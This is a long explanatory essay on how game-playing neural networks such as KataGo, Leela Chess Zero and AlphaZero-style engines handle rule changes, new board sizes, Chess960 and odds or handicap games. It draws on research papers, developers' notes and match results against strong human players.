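Experiments so far have tested the network on a new board, a new goal or a new game. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) moved the "brick", the one square on a 7 × 7 grid that neither player can use. Each player tries to get four in a row, and the second player wins if the board fills up without a line. The first player can force a win wherever the brick is.

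Tan and Motani trained an AlphaZero-style engine for two weeks with the brick always on D4, the centre square, using 100 simulations per move. They then moved the brick one square diagonally, to E5. The opponent was a conventional program that looked two moves ahead and scored positions with a hand-written formula. This program won all its games as first player with the brick on either square, so Tan and Motani treated it as a stand-in for perfect play.

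With the brick on D4, the AlphaZero engine moved first and won all 100 games, even without search. With the brick on E5, it lost all 100, and ten times as much search did not change the result. A search program with no neural network, running 10,000 simulations per move, scored 51–49 as first player on both boards.

The engine had all the information it needed, because one of its input grids showed where the brick was. But that grid had been the same in every training game, so training didn't teach the network to respond to changes in it. The network's fully connected output layers may have made matters worse, because what the network learned about one part of the board didn't automatically apply elsewhere.

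Varying the brick's position during training largely fixed the problem. Tan and Motani trained one engine with the brick placed at random on D3 or D4, and another with it placed at random on D3, D4 or C3. Both engines then beat the conventional program 100–0 with the brick on E5. In a broader test, Tan and Motani put the brick on each of the 49 squares in turn and ran ten games per square, with the AlphaZero engine moving first.

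| Brick squares in training | Games won, 100 simulations | Games won, 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| D3, D4 | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| C3, D3, D4 | 90.4% | 98.6% |

Search helped much more in this test than the result at E5 alone suggests. With 1,000 simulations, the engine trained on only one brick position won almost three quarters of its games, although it still lost every game at E5. The total across 49 positions is also better evidence than the 100 games at one position, because two engines that play nearly the same game each time will finish 100–0 or 0–100 however small the difference in strength.

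The improvement from three brick squares is partly due to the reflections of every game that Tan and Motani added to the training data. The reflection of C3 across a diagonal of the board is E5, so the engine trained with C3 had probably seen the test position. The engine trained on only D3 and D4 had not, but it won there too. Reflections turn the three squares into the nine at the centre of the board. Even if the engine trained on all three won every game with the brick on one of those nine, it must have won at least 353 of the other 400 games (88%), so most of the improvement extended to positions that were new to it.

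*The Othello AI Arena* (2025), a benchmark for programs that have limited time to adapt to altered boards, includes an informal comparison with a person. An experienced board game player tried Othello with blocked squares, then the same layout with a new rule that let captures jump over the blocks. Within two games, the player worked out that the second version was closer to ordinary Othello than to the first. The player also described trying unusual moves when a rule seemed to have changed. This was one person, and game engines normally get the new rules from their simulator. But an engine's fixed weights can't change during a match in response to what it finds.

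### Building networks from a description of the rules

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and has to play it soon afterwards. In the main international competition, programs typically have about ten minutes to prepare. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as less general than these programs because people have to design its input and output layers. General game players generate theirs from the rules.

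In *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, McEwan and Thielscher combined the two approaches. Their engine, Generalised AlphaZero, translates a game's rules into a network of logical statements, whose size determines the size of the neural network's input. They trained engines on Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim, transferred the weights to variants of each game, and measured how many rounds of training an engine needed to reach a set number of wins against a standard search program.

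Transfer often saved a lot of training. In a version of Breakthrough with the goal reversed, a transferred engine needed 150 rounds, compared with 1,500 for one trained from scratch. For Connect-5, in which players need five in a row, the figures were 500 and 2,700. These results come from the best of many settings the researchers tried, so an engineer who has to choose settings in advance should expect somewhat smaller savings.

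Changing the board size caused negative transfer. On 5 × 6 and 4 × 7 Breakthrough boards, the transferred engines did worse than new ones for several hundred rounds. Soemers and colleagues, however, had found board size to be one of the easier changes and a reversed goal among the hardest, at least before fine-tuning. The results probably differ because of the networks. A convolutional network applies the same filters to any board, while a new board size in Generalised AlphaZero changes the input layer, so the old weights receive unfamiliar data. How well an engine copes with a rule change depends partly on how its network represents the game.

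McEwan and Thielscher also trained engines to imitate several expert networks, each from a different variant, before transferring the engines. These engines beat the other transferred engines in 14 of 16 variants. They usually reached the target within 150 rounds, even on variants they had not seen. They struggled with reversed goals when none of their experts had played a game of that kind, but adding an expert from such a game improved the results.

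A rule description can set the size of a network, and it could also help the network play a changed game without further training (zero-shot transfer). Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* that such descriptions contain information that could make successful zero-shot transfer plausible. Their method uses the description mainly to match pieces, and partly relies on consistent piece names. *Distance-Based Mapping for General Game Playing* (2021) notes that general game playing scrambles the names, so a program there has to recognise a knight by what it does.

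A network could react to a reversed goal without training on it only if the goal were part of its input. In *A Graph Neural Network Reasoner for Game Description Language*, Gunawan, Ruan and Huang (2022) gave a network a graph of the rules and trained it to work out facts about the game, such as which moves are legal. They report "some capability of transfer learning across games". This is a step towards a network that can read rules, but the simulator can already find the legal moves, and an engine also has to judge which of them are good.

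Several projects from late 2026 give the rules to a language model instead. The language model that wrote Garrido Merchán's Nim network was given the rules, the input and output formats, and a worked example from a simpler game. This approach produces a new network for each game, so the old weights don't have to transfer. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) sets a harder test: given a game's source code, the model must produce a single network that can play levels it wasn't shown. The paper uses 20 unpublished families of games and holds back about half the levels of each, but leaves tests on games the model has never been told about to future work. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) has language models devise the playing algorithms, and evaluates them on 19 held-out games and 360 environments built from rules in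 Wikipedia.

### From small networks to superhuman engines

The networks in most of these experiments were far smaller and had far less training than those in superhuman engines. Soemers and colleagues' Hex networks had 222,464 weights. Their training totalled 160 hours on one graphics processor, and KataGo needed more than 70 times as much to overtake ELF OpenGo. A win rate against a briefly trained opponent is also weak evidence of how a network would perform at the highest level. If the 19 × 19 Hex network had trained until it was superhuman, a network trained on a 9 × 9 board would surely not have beaten it in every game.

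McEwan and Thielscher found that fully trained networks adapted faster to the most similar variants of a game, while partly trained networks adapted faster to the least similar. If the same holds at a larger scale, more training would help an engine adapt to small rule changes but slow its adaptation to large ones. They tested this only on simple games, so it is hard to say whether a superhuman network would transfer better or worse.

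A small network can play a small game very well. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports that a network with two hidden layers of 512 units can reach perfect play on a 9 × 9 Hex board. The Brick Tic-Tac-Toe engine also won every game in its training setting against a near-perfect opponent, so weak play can't explain why it failed when the brick moved. The more important difference from chess and Go is probably the variety of positions in training. The engine began every training game with the same brick in the same place, whereas self-play in Go covers an enormous range of positions, though always under the rules chosen for training.

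The failure at Misère Hex depends less on scale. The inputs don't record the goal, so a stronger Hex network would be better at building a connecting chain, which loses in Misère Hex.

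## Training one network on many rule sets

An obvious remedy for the Misère Hex failure is to train one network on both Hex and Misère Hex, with an input that specifies the goal. KataGo does something similar for the rules of Go. The same network can play under Chinese or Japanese scoring, with many values of komi and on many board sizes, and the user only has to specify which rules apply.

### Rules as inputs

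The original KataGo network, as Wu describes it, receives 18 grids that describe each point of the board and ten numbers that describe the whole game. Five of the numbers record whether each of the last five moves was a pass, and the other five concern the rules. One is the komi from the perspective of the player to move, divided by 15. Two identify the ko rule, one shows whether suicide (a move that captures the player's own stones) is legal, and one gives the combined parity of the komi and the board size. The first layer turns the ten numbers into an amount that it adds at every point of the board, so changing the komi from 6.5 to 7.5 affects the calculation everywhere.

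The Brick Tic-Tac-Toe engine had an input for the brick too, but that input never varied in training, and the engine didn't learn to use it. KataGo avoids this by choosing rules at random for each self-play game. In the original training run, each game used one of two superko rules and either allowed or banned suicide, with equal probability. The komi came from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, cut off at three standard deviations and rounded to a whole or half point. In 5% of games the standard deviation was 10, so that the network also trained on very lopsided values.

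At first, 37.5% of games were played on the full 19 × 19 board, and this share rose to 50% after two days. The rest were played on boards from 9 × 9 to 18 × 18, with larger boards more common. These proportions imply that about 1% of the 4.2 million games, or roughly 40,000, were on 9 × 9.

Later versions added more options. According to KataGo's earlier rules page, the program supports area and territory scoring, three ko rules and three "tax" rules. The first tax rule leaves the score unchanged. Under the second, points surrounded in a seki don't count. A seki is a standoff in which neither side can capture the other without losing its own stones first. The third, an ancient Chinese practice, does the same and also deducts two points from a player for each separate living group. A "button" option gives half a point to the first player to pass. KataGo doesn't support the button with territory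 scoring, so there are 54 combinations before counting komi and board size.

The network's style of play changes with these settings. In *Some more group tax games! ("ancient" rules)*, Wu, who posts online as lightvector, shared games that KataGo played under the group tax. It put less emphasis on territory and more on the centre, where stones help to link groups, and it avoided the early corner invasions associated with AI play. This is one expert's impression of a few games, but the changes make sense for a rule that penalises having many groups.

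Earlier Go engines had nothing comparable. Leela Zero, a volunteer project that reproduced DeepMind's methods for Go, used Tromp–Taylor rules and a komi of 7.5, and its network accepted only 19 × 19 boards. Wu notes that almost all major reproductions of AlphaZero in Go also fixed the board size and rules. As far as he knew when he wrote *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, every major project had also trained under area scoring, because it lets players capture all the dead stones at the end without changing the result. SAI, an offshoot of Leela Zero, supports any komi, but users have to recompile it with different settings to play on 9 × 9.

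### One set of weights for many boards

KataGo's convolutional filters run on boards of any size, but graphics processors work on batches of positions that all have the same dimensions. To train on mixed sizes, KataGo places each smaller board inside a grid as large as the biggest board in the batch and fills the spare space with zeros. Filters near the edge of the smaller board write nonzero values into that space, so the program resets it to zero after each convolution. It also averages only over points on the real board. A 9 × 9 position therefore gives the same outputs whether or not a 19 × 19 position is in the batch.

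Filters also have a limited reach, because each 3 × 3 filter carries information only one point further. The smallest network in Wu's paper has a 5 × 5 filter followed by twelve 3 × 3 filters, for a total reach of 14 points, while opposite edges of a full board are 18 points apart. Global pooling gets around this by summarising the whole board and feeding the summary back to every point. For each of its internal grids, a pooling layer calculates three numbers:

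- the average over the board
- that average multiplied by (b − 14)/10, where b is the width of the board
- the maximum

The second number is included because the same average represents a different number of points on each board size. A feature present on a tenth of the points covers about 8 points on 9 × 9 and 36 on 19 × 19. The multiplier runs from −0.5 to 0.5 over the sizes used in training, so the network can learn to adjust for size. For the value output, the average times ((b − 14)² − 10)/100 replaces the maximum, since scores grow with the area of the board. When Wu removed global pooling from most of the network, the network needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength.

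That test and the matches against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo used only 19 × 19 boards, and the matches also kept the komi at 7.5. The paper therefore measures KataGo's strength under one rule set and offers only indirect evidence that the same weights work under the others. Wu thought randomising the games very likely had only a limited effect on strength, but didn't run a version without randomisation. KataGo's notes on its methods describe the network as superhuman on every size from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19, and estimate that early training on mixed sizes is at least as fast as training on 19 × 19 alone, but give no figures for either claim.

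### When the scoring rule changes the best move

Area and territory scoring usually favour the same moves. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) includes an exception involving neutral points, the empty points between the two sides that are in neither side's territory. Placing a stone on one earns a point under area scoring but not under territory scoring.

In this position, White has a living group in the corner but will eventually have to spend two moves inside it to keep it alive. Black can either play a probing move inside the corner or connect some stones. Under Japanese rules, Black wins by 6 points before komi either way. White's two defensive moves each fill a point of White's own territory, and their timing doesn't matter.

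Under area scoring, timing matters because a turn spent on defence can't be used to fill a neutral point. If Black probes first, White makes the defensive moves as usual, and Black wins by 7. If Black connects instead, White also connects and lets the corner's survival depend on a ko. To win a ko, a player usually needs threats elsewhere that the opponent must answer, and Black has none. Starting the ko early would also reduce the number of defensive moves White needs from two to one. So both players fill neutral points. White settles the ko and defends the corner only after these points run out, when there is nothing else to gain.

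White has gained one extra move this way. On a 7 × 7 board with every point owned, the count changes from 28–21 to 27–22, so Black's margin falls from 7 to 5. With a komi of 6, White would win by probing but lose by connecting.

The example shows what a network has to learn, but not that KataGo's network has learned it, because the analysis comes from an opening book. KataGo's developers built the book by running long searches and forcing the program to examine moves it would normally neglect. In another line in the book, a Black move is as good as any other under Japanese rules but loses under Chinese rules at a fair komi, because White can create a seki with two points inside it. KataGo misjudged that line in ordinary analysis, and the book's longer searches corrected the error.

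The scoring system can also change how many moves are optimal. In one early 9 × 9 position in KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*, about 14 or 15 replies for White seem optimal under area scoring, compared with 8 under Japanese scoring. Area scores normally change in steps of two, so a small loss of points often doesn't change the result.

### One corner under four sets of rules

In *A mysterious corner*, Go forum user Yakago tested KataGo's consistency more directly. Yakago took a common opening that can end with Black holding the corner or with a seki, and had KataGo evaluate both outcomes under four combinations of rules and komi. Each search ran for at least 25,000 visits. The table shows the estimates from White's side.

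| Rules and komi | Black corner: White's lead | White's winning chance | Seki: White's lead | White's winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 6.5 | 1.0 | 60.2% | −0.1 | 46.5% |
| Chinese, 7.5 | 1.3 | 64.4% | 1.0 | 57.2% |
| Chinese, 6.5 | 0.4 | 49.7% | 1.2 | 54.1% |
| Chinese, 5.5 | −0.5 | 50.1% | −0.9 | 43.3% |

A full board has 361 points, so if the players own all of them, Black's margin under Chinese rules must be odd. A margin of 7 wins at a komi of 5.5 or 6.5, and a margin of 5 loses at both. White's chances should therefore be the same at these two values and higher at 7.5. The estimates for the ordinary corner follow this pattern closely, and Wu found White's lead within about 0.2 points of what it should be.

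The seki leaves one neutral point that neither player can fill, which makes Black's margin even. Komi of 6.5 and 7.5 should then be nearly equivalent, and the big drop should come at 5.5, as it does in the table. The network's parity input can't account for this, because it depends only on the komi and the board size. Wu had supplied that input because parity is very hard for a network to learn by itself, as Zhou and Riis also found in Nim. He wasn't sure that KataGo would get the seki right.

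The estimates of White's lead in the seki are much worse. Lowering the komi by a point should reduce White's lead by about a point, but when the komi dropped from 7.5 to 6.5, the estimated lead rose from 1.0 to 1.2. Wu put the errors at close to one point. He suggested that KataGo might be slightly worse at some sekis than engines that specialise in one rule set, because it has to learn how a rare shape interacts with every combination of rules. Nobody in the discussion ran a specialised engine on the same position, so this is a guess. The measurements also cover only one corner and one network.

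### Boards larger than 19 × 19

The changes so far have all been within the range of KataGo's training. A particular mix of komi, board size and ko rule may be rare or even new, but the network has trained on values on either side of it, so it can interpolate. On a 30 × 30 board, the network has to extrapolate, or extend a pattern beyond the largest board it trained on.

On boards larger than those used in training, some of the network's internal values go far outside their usual range. In Wu's original design, the multiplier for the value output stays between −0.10 and 0.15 during training. On a 29 × 29 board it is 2.15, about 14 times the maximum in training. The network may still give sensible results with such values, but it was never trained on them.

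The developers' own expectations for large boards have varied. In 2020 they released an edition of KataGo that supports boards up to 29 × 29. In the release notes, they predicted that it would play strongly with no extra training, but less well as boards got larger, especially where very large groups are at risk. The methods notes describe networks from the same year as playing "at a high level" on boards with sides in the 20s and 30s. But *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained networks, warns that the official ones "start to behave nonsensically" on boards with sides in the 30s. The networks had changed by then, and the release notes had said that bigger networks might extrapolate worse. It is also possible that nobody had looked closely at the larger boards in 2020.

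The best figures come from a volunteer called Friday9i, who fine-tuned the official network for large boards and reported the results in the forum thread *Game programs for boards more than 19x19*. Friday9i ran matches of about 400 games between the fine-tuned network and an official network, with 1,000 visits per move. The percentages below are expected scores calculated from the Elo differences.

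| Board | Official network's play, as Friday9i describes it | Advantage of the large-board network |
|---|---|---|
| 19 × 19 | Normal | About 25 Elo (54%) |
| 25 × 25 | Strong | About 200 Elo (76%) |
| 29 × 29 | Occasional errors, such as passing too early | About 600 Elo (97%) |
| 30 × 30 to 40 × 40 | Frequent errors | Wins most games; no figure |
| Above 40 × 40 | Needs supervision to avoid major mistakes or refusing to play | No figure |

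The 29 × 29 match ended with 395 wins, 9 losses and a draw, so the official network was almost certainly far below its potential at that size. The result at 19 × 19 could be chance, since Wu gives a margin of about 36 Elo for a match of 400 games. These matches show how much fine-tuning can add, but they didn't test the official network against people on large boards. It might still beat a person easily at 25 × 25. The descriptions in the middle column are one experienced user's observations.

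Fine-tuning changed the weights but kept the network's structure, so the official network's failures on large boards must come mainly from its training. The extra training took more than a year on three consumer graphics cards. The improved network still sometimes misjudges the score on boards wider than 37 lines and can leave neutral points unfilled on boards wider than 40.

Friday9i was surprised to find that the official network plays quite well on a 7 × 50 board. That board is far longer than any used in the official training, but it has only 350 points, 11 fewer than a standard board, so total area may matter more than length.

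A network called Rect15 was trained in a short test run in 2020 on rectangular boards no larger than 15 × 15, so it has to extrapolate to play on 19 × 19. The *Extra Networks* page describes it as weak at that size by the standards of Go engines, but possibly still very strong by those of human amateurs. A 19 × 19 board has 1.6 times as many points as a 15 × 15 board, about the same increase as from 19 × 19 to 24 × 24, where the official networks also hold up well. But the page gives no games or ratings for Rect15, and its description reads more like a prediction than a test result.

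### Gaining one board size and losing others

In 2023 KataGo's developers fine-tuned a network for 9 × 9 Go to help build an opening book. The training took about three months on three home graphics cards. In some fast tests the new network was as much as 200 Elo stronger on 9 × 9 than the official networks, according to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, although the figure depends heavily on the openings and number of visits used. So the general network was well short of what the same structure could achieve on 9 × 9, a size that made up a small share of its training games.

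As the network improved on 9 × 9, it got worse on other boards. It can still play on 19 × 19, but its evaluations there have become less accurate and have drifted well away from fair, and it seems to have lost some important joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts all the weights to suit the current games, even if that makes the network worse at games it no longer trains on. The developers had included a tiny number of games on boards from 7 × 7 to 11 × 11 to preserve some sense of how play changes with board size, but none on 19 × 19. They describe the decline but don't give a rating for the network on 19 × 19.

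Friday9i's large-board network, by contrast, remained at least roughly as strong as before on 19 × 19. About 85% of its training data came from KataGo's ordinary games and about 15% from new games on large boards. The two projects differed in other ways too, but the contrast fits the usual explanation of forgetting, and it suggests that an engine can learn a new variant without losing the old one if its training includes both. KataGo's official networks still don't fully incorporate these improvements, and the release notes for KataGo 1.16.5 direct users to the special networks for 9 × 9 and for boards above 19 × 19.

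### A rule change with no input

The correction to KataGo's Japanese-style rules around the start of 2021 is a small example of a rule change that the inputs don't record. Territory scoring is awkward for self-play because capturing dead stones can require players to fill in their own territory, which loses points. KataGo therefore plays two extra phases after the normal game. The first changes the ko rules, and the second gives players a point for each move so that they can capture dead stones without losing points.

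Wu's *KataGo rules bug* (2020) explains the flaw. In a shape called double ko death, Black's stones are dead, but two kos let Black keep threatening White. White should be able to leave the position alone. To do so in the first extra phase, White had to lift a temporary ban on retaking one of the kos, but the program allowed this only if the retaking move would capture a single stone. At the critical moment it would have captured three, so White had to play an additional move and lost a point. Wu's solution was to base the test on the one marked stone instead.

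Networks trained before the correction learned from games in which White lost that point, and their input for territory scoring is the same under both versions of the rule. Search can't easily correct their outdated evaluations because the extra phases come after normal play ends, often hundreds of moves away. According to KataGo's release notes for version 1.8.0, new networks would need time to "gradually adjust". Wu had ruled out a complete redesign of the rules partly because the existing networks and training data had to remain usable.

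The practical effect is probably small, because double ko death is uncommon and the error is a single point. The warning about old networks comes from the developers, who published no test of how often those networks get such positions wrong. KataGo still differs from the official Japanese rules in a few rarer cases. In one, called "three points without capturing", it follows the traditional ruling, while the modern rules treat the position as a seki in which Black gets only two points.

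## Changed starting positions: Chess960, piece odds and handicap Go

KataGo trained under many rule sets, but in 2020 Leela Chess Zero had learned almost entirely from games that began with the ordinary chess position. Two popular forms of chess start from other positions. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and in odds games the stronger player begins without one or more pieces. In handicap Go, the weaker player places extra stones on the board before the game starts. The rules barely change in each case, so the main risk is distribution shift, meaning that the positions differ from those the program trained on.

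### Chess960

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, puts the pieces on each player's back row in one of 960 orders, the same for both sides. Castling is the only rule that needs care. The king and rook finish on the same squares as in ordinary chess, wherever they started. A king on f1 can therefore reach g1 either by castling or by an ordinary move, so its destination alone doesn't identify the move. One solution is to record castling as the king moving onto its own rook's square. *ChessLC0 / encoding_simple.py*, a third-party program that prepares positions for a Leela-style network, does this even for ordinary chess.

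The inputs also had to change. In ordinary chess, they only need to record whether a player may still castle on each side, because the castling rook is always in the corner. The release notes quoted in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* list a new data format that can encode Chess960 castling. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (May 2020) announced that the last components were in place and that training could begin.

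By then the developers had trained a small Chess960 network to test the code. A forum user found it weak and used an ordinary network as a baseline instead. The user guessed that proper Chess960 training would add 100 to 150 Elo, mostly through better early play, since positions from shuffled starts gradually become hard to tell from ordinary ones.

Ordinary training was enough for Leela to play Chess960 (also called Fischer Random Chess, or FRC) well. In November 2020, Nay Lin Tun reported in *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!* that Leela was the only engine still unbeaten in the Chess960 event of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). A developer quoted in the thread said that the network was "not FRC adapted" and didn't account for details such as which rook the opponent could still castle with.

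Other users were less impressed. One said that older Leela networks had been more than 50 Elo weaker in Chess960 than in ordinary chess. Another pointed out that Leela had drawn all six games against Ethereal, which it led by 200 Elo on an ordinary chess rating list. A lead of that size predicts about 4.6 points from six games, and Leela scored 3. But the ratings came from games with different hardware and time limits, and six games is a very small sample. The tournament standings don't show whether Leela was weaker in Chess960 either, because some of its rivals also used networks without Chess960 training, and the order may stay the same if every engine gets weaker.

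People also get weaker, possibly by more than engines do, because they can't use the openings they have memorised. In *Chess960 Superhumans!*, a grandmaster's commentary on TCEC games, Sadler (2021) suggests that the gap between humans and engines is even larger in Chess960 than in normal chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that in odds games a human needs about 100 Elo more to match Leela when the pieces are also shuffled. Both are expert judgements rather than measurements. If they are right, an engine can play below its best in Chess960 and still be further ahead of people than in normal chess.

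### The assumption of a perfect opponent

Odds games cause a different problem. Suppose that an engine without its queen has two moves to choose from. The first leads to a slow but certain loss. The second sets a trap that loses immediately if the opponent sees it, but a particular human would miss it 30% of the time, leaving an even game. Against perfect play both moves are worth −1, so the engine has no reason to set the trap. Against this human, the trap is worth

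0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.7

and is clearly the better choice.

Leela searches as if its opponent were perfect, a side effect of applying the same search formula to both players' moves. When the opponent is to move, visits gradually concentrate on the opponent's best reply, so a trap's average value falls towards the value of its refutation. The network has a similar bias because it learned the value of positions from games between equally strong players, in which a player who was a queen down nearly always lost.

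More search can make an engine worse at odds chess. In *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), a paper by an independent researcher, Leela gives queen odds to a fixed opponent. With ordinary search, its win rate rises from 23.4% at 100 visits per move to 35.3% at 800, then falls to 25.4% at 20,000. Joshi notes that longer searches make Leela play more like the strongest ordinary engines, which are weaker at odds chess. A likely reason is that a long search uses hardly any of its visits on the opponent's plausible mistakes, while a short one still uses some. Leela's operators had been limiting its search at queen odds to about 800 visits.

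### Changing the network and the search

*The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes the Leela Chess Zero project's first remedy, a setting called contempt. Contempt adjusts the network's predicted chances of a win, a draw and a loss for a rating difference that the user supplies, such as 250 Elo for knight odds. It does not change the policy output, so a promising trap may still have a low prior, and the developers recommended at least 10,000 visits per move.

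With contempt, Leela Chess Zero played reasonably when up to a rook and a knight down, but poorly without its bishops. According to the project's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected pawn weaknesses that bishops would normally cover. The inputs showed that the bishops were missing but, like the Brick Tic-Tac-Toe engine, the network hadn't learned how this should affect its play.

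The developers then fine-tuned networks for odds play. According to Marcogio9 (2024) in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, the training games were knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human players, so the value output could learn how often such an opponent makes mistakes. The new network no longer needed contempt, and it chose sensible moves with fewer visits and more pieces missing.

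Leela still depended on its training conditions. White was always the stronger player in the training games, so to give odds as Black, Leela needed a version of the program that swaps the colours before using the network. One network came to handle knight, bishop and rook odds, as well as knight odds in Chess960. But as of late 2025, Leela did much better without its queen than without both rooks, although the team estimated that the two handicaps were almost equal. Leela had a network for queen odds but none for two-rook odds, and the team thought that training one might change this.

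Joshi instead changed the search, using a method called search-contempt. It uses the normal formula for the engine's own moves. For the opponent's moves, it uses the formula only up to a fixed number of visits, then freezes the share of visits each reply has received and picks later replies at random in those proportions. If the limit is 40 visits, and 28 go to the correct reply and 12 to a natural mistake, each later visit has a 30% chance of going to the mistake, however bad it proves to be. The engine therefore searches deeply for its own moves but treats its opponent as a player who looks only a little way ahead.

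| Visits per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

This is the most informative evidence on the assumption of a perfect opponent, because only the search changed. Joshi also reports a gain of 150 Elo against people online.

Tricking people may not account for all of the improvement. In the discussion below *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), one user suggested that the odds versions of Leela would do less well against other engines. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to tune them, disagreed. He argued that a player who is behind should avoid even trades against any opponent, since being down 9 to 8 is better than being down 5 to 4. In the team's tests, the odds versions did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. Kaufman thought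 their advantage was probably smaller against traditional programs, but still clear.

### Results against grandmasters

The table lists the best-known matches. A time limit of 3+2 means each player has three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. In "queen for knight", Leela starts without its queen and the opponent without a knight.

| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Leela's network | Time limit | Score (Leela first) |
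|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Ordinary, with contempt | Various, fast | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | Odds | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Odds | Various, fast | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | Odds | 60+30 | 3–4, one game left |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Odds | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Odds | 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
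| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | Odds (rook) | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, so Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) treats the difference between their results as a sign of how much the odds network helped. In the 3+2 games alone, Navara scored 75% and Liang 20%, a difference of about 430 Elo. This estimate is based on 16 games against two different people, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger. The network almost certainly helped, though. According to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4%, without a win, in 80 earlier games against the version that Nakamura faced.

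More time helps the human a great deal. Benjamin, a former US champion whose rating was well below Nakamura's, had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reports that Benjamin led 4–3 with one of eight games left, so he could no longer lose the match.

In Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela gave rook odds in 31 games against players with an average rating of 2166. The humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on a single RTX 5090 graphics card. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a performance rating of 2321. In blitz games at the same odds against top-50 grandmasters, its performance rating was 2909. The Leela Chess Zero project concludes that slower games are worth about 600 Elo to the human at rook odds, compared with about 500 in ordinary chess. But against only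 the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2417, which reduces the gap to about 490. The evidence that extra time helps humans more in odds games than in ordinary chess is therefore weak.

Leela scored 75% against the untitled players in Jerusalem and 68% against the titled ones, a smaller difference than their ratings predict. The team attributes this to another built-in assumption, that the opponent is strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. Because of it, the program often accepts an early draw by repetition when the human has come out of the opening well. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on. The Jerusalem games don't clearly support this explanation, because the untitled players drew only 3 of their 14 games and the titled players 5 of 17. A clearer example is Pablo Restrepo, rated 2082 on Lichess, who reported five draws in 14 games at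 rook odds. In two of them Restrepo closed the position and moved the king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves. Assuming a fallible opponent of fixed strength instead of a perfect one worked very well on average, but the engine doesn't revise its estimate of that strength during a game.

The organisers of these events also choose conditions that make the games competitive. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games at queen-for-knight odds. After 300 games in which Leela scored over 86%, the organiser allowed players an extra second per move. Xiong still lost more than he won on his first day at the new time limit, but he was the only player to finish ahead. He credited earlier practice against the queen-odds version, so he too was adapting to an unusual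 game. Leela had no network for this handicap and used one trained for rook odds.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, taking Black with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first game heavily and won the second by 4½ points. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that he won the third by 11½ points in 221 moves.

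Shin also had much more time. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move throughout. The program had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo therefore had about 37 minutes in total for the third game. A machine-written news brief, DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, lists the hardware as four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020.

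PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves the handicap out of its headline, but the handicap changes what the result means. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin started the third game 18½ points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. He finished 11½ points ahead, so KataGo won back about 7 points. If the second game started with the same lead, KataGo won back about 14. These figures probably exaggerate the difference in skill, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to keep the game simple. Still, one would expect such figures when a stronger player gives slightly too large a handicap.

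A 99% chance of winning is compatible with Shin's defeat in the first game, because an engine's estimate of this kind is for a game between two players of its own strength. It doesn't account for the mistakes that a human would make against KataGo, just as ordinary Leela's evaluation doesn't account for a grandmaster's mistakes at queen odds.

It's unlikely that KataGo lost because the start was unfamiliar. Two extra black stones on an otherwise empty Go board look much like an ordinary opening, whereas ordinary chess never begins without a knight. KataGo had also trained on some games with very lopsided komi, and a komi far below the fair value gives Black a head start, as handicap stones do. By a rough calculation, Black would have started at least 18½ points ahead in about 7,000 games of the original training run, and later networks have trained on many more games.

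Shin's approach fits this explanation. In the second game he chose a long, complicated corner sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo fewer chances to catch up. According to the 羊城晚报 report, strong players who receive a handicap against an engine do best to avoid fights and protect their lead. The attack that let a human beat KataGo even after giving it nine stones instead relies on a specific error in the engine's evaluation.

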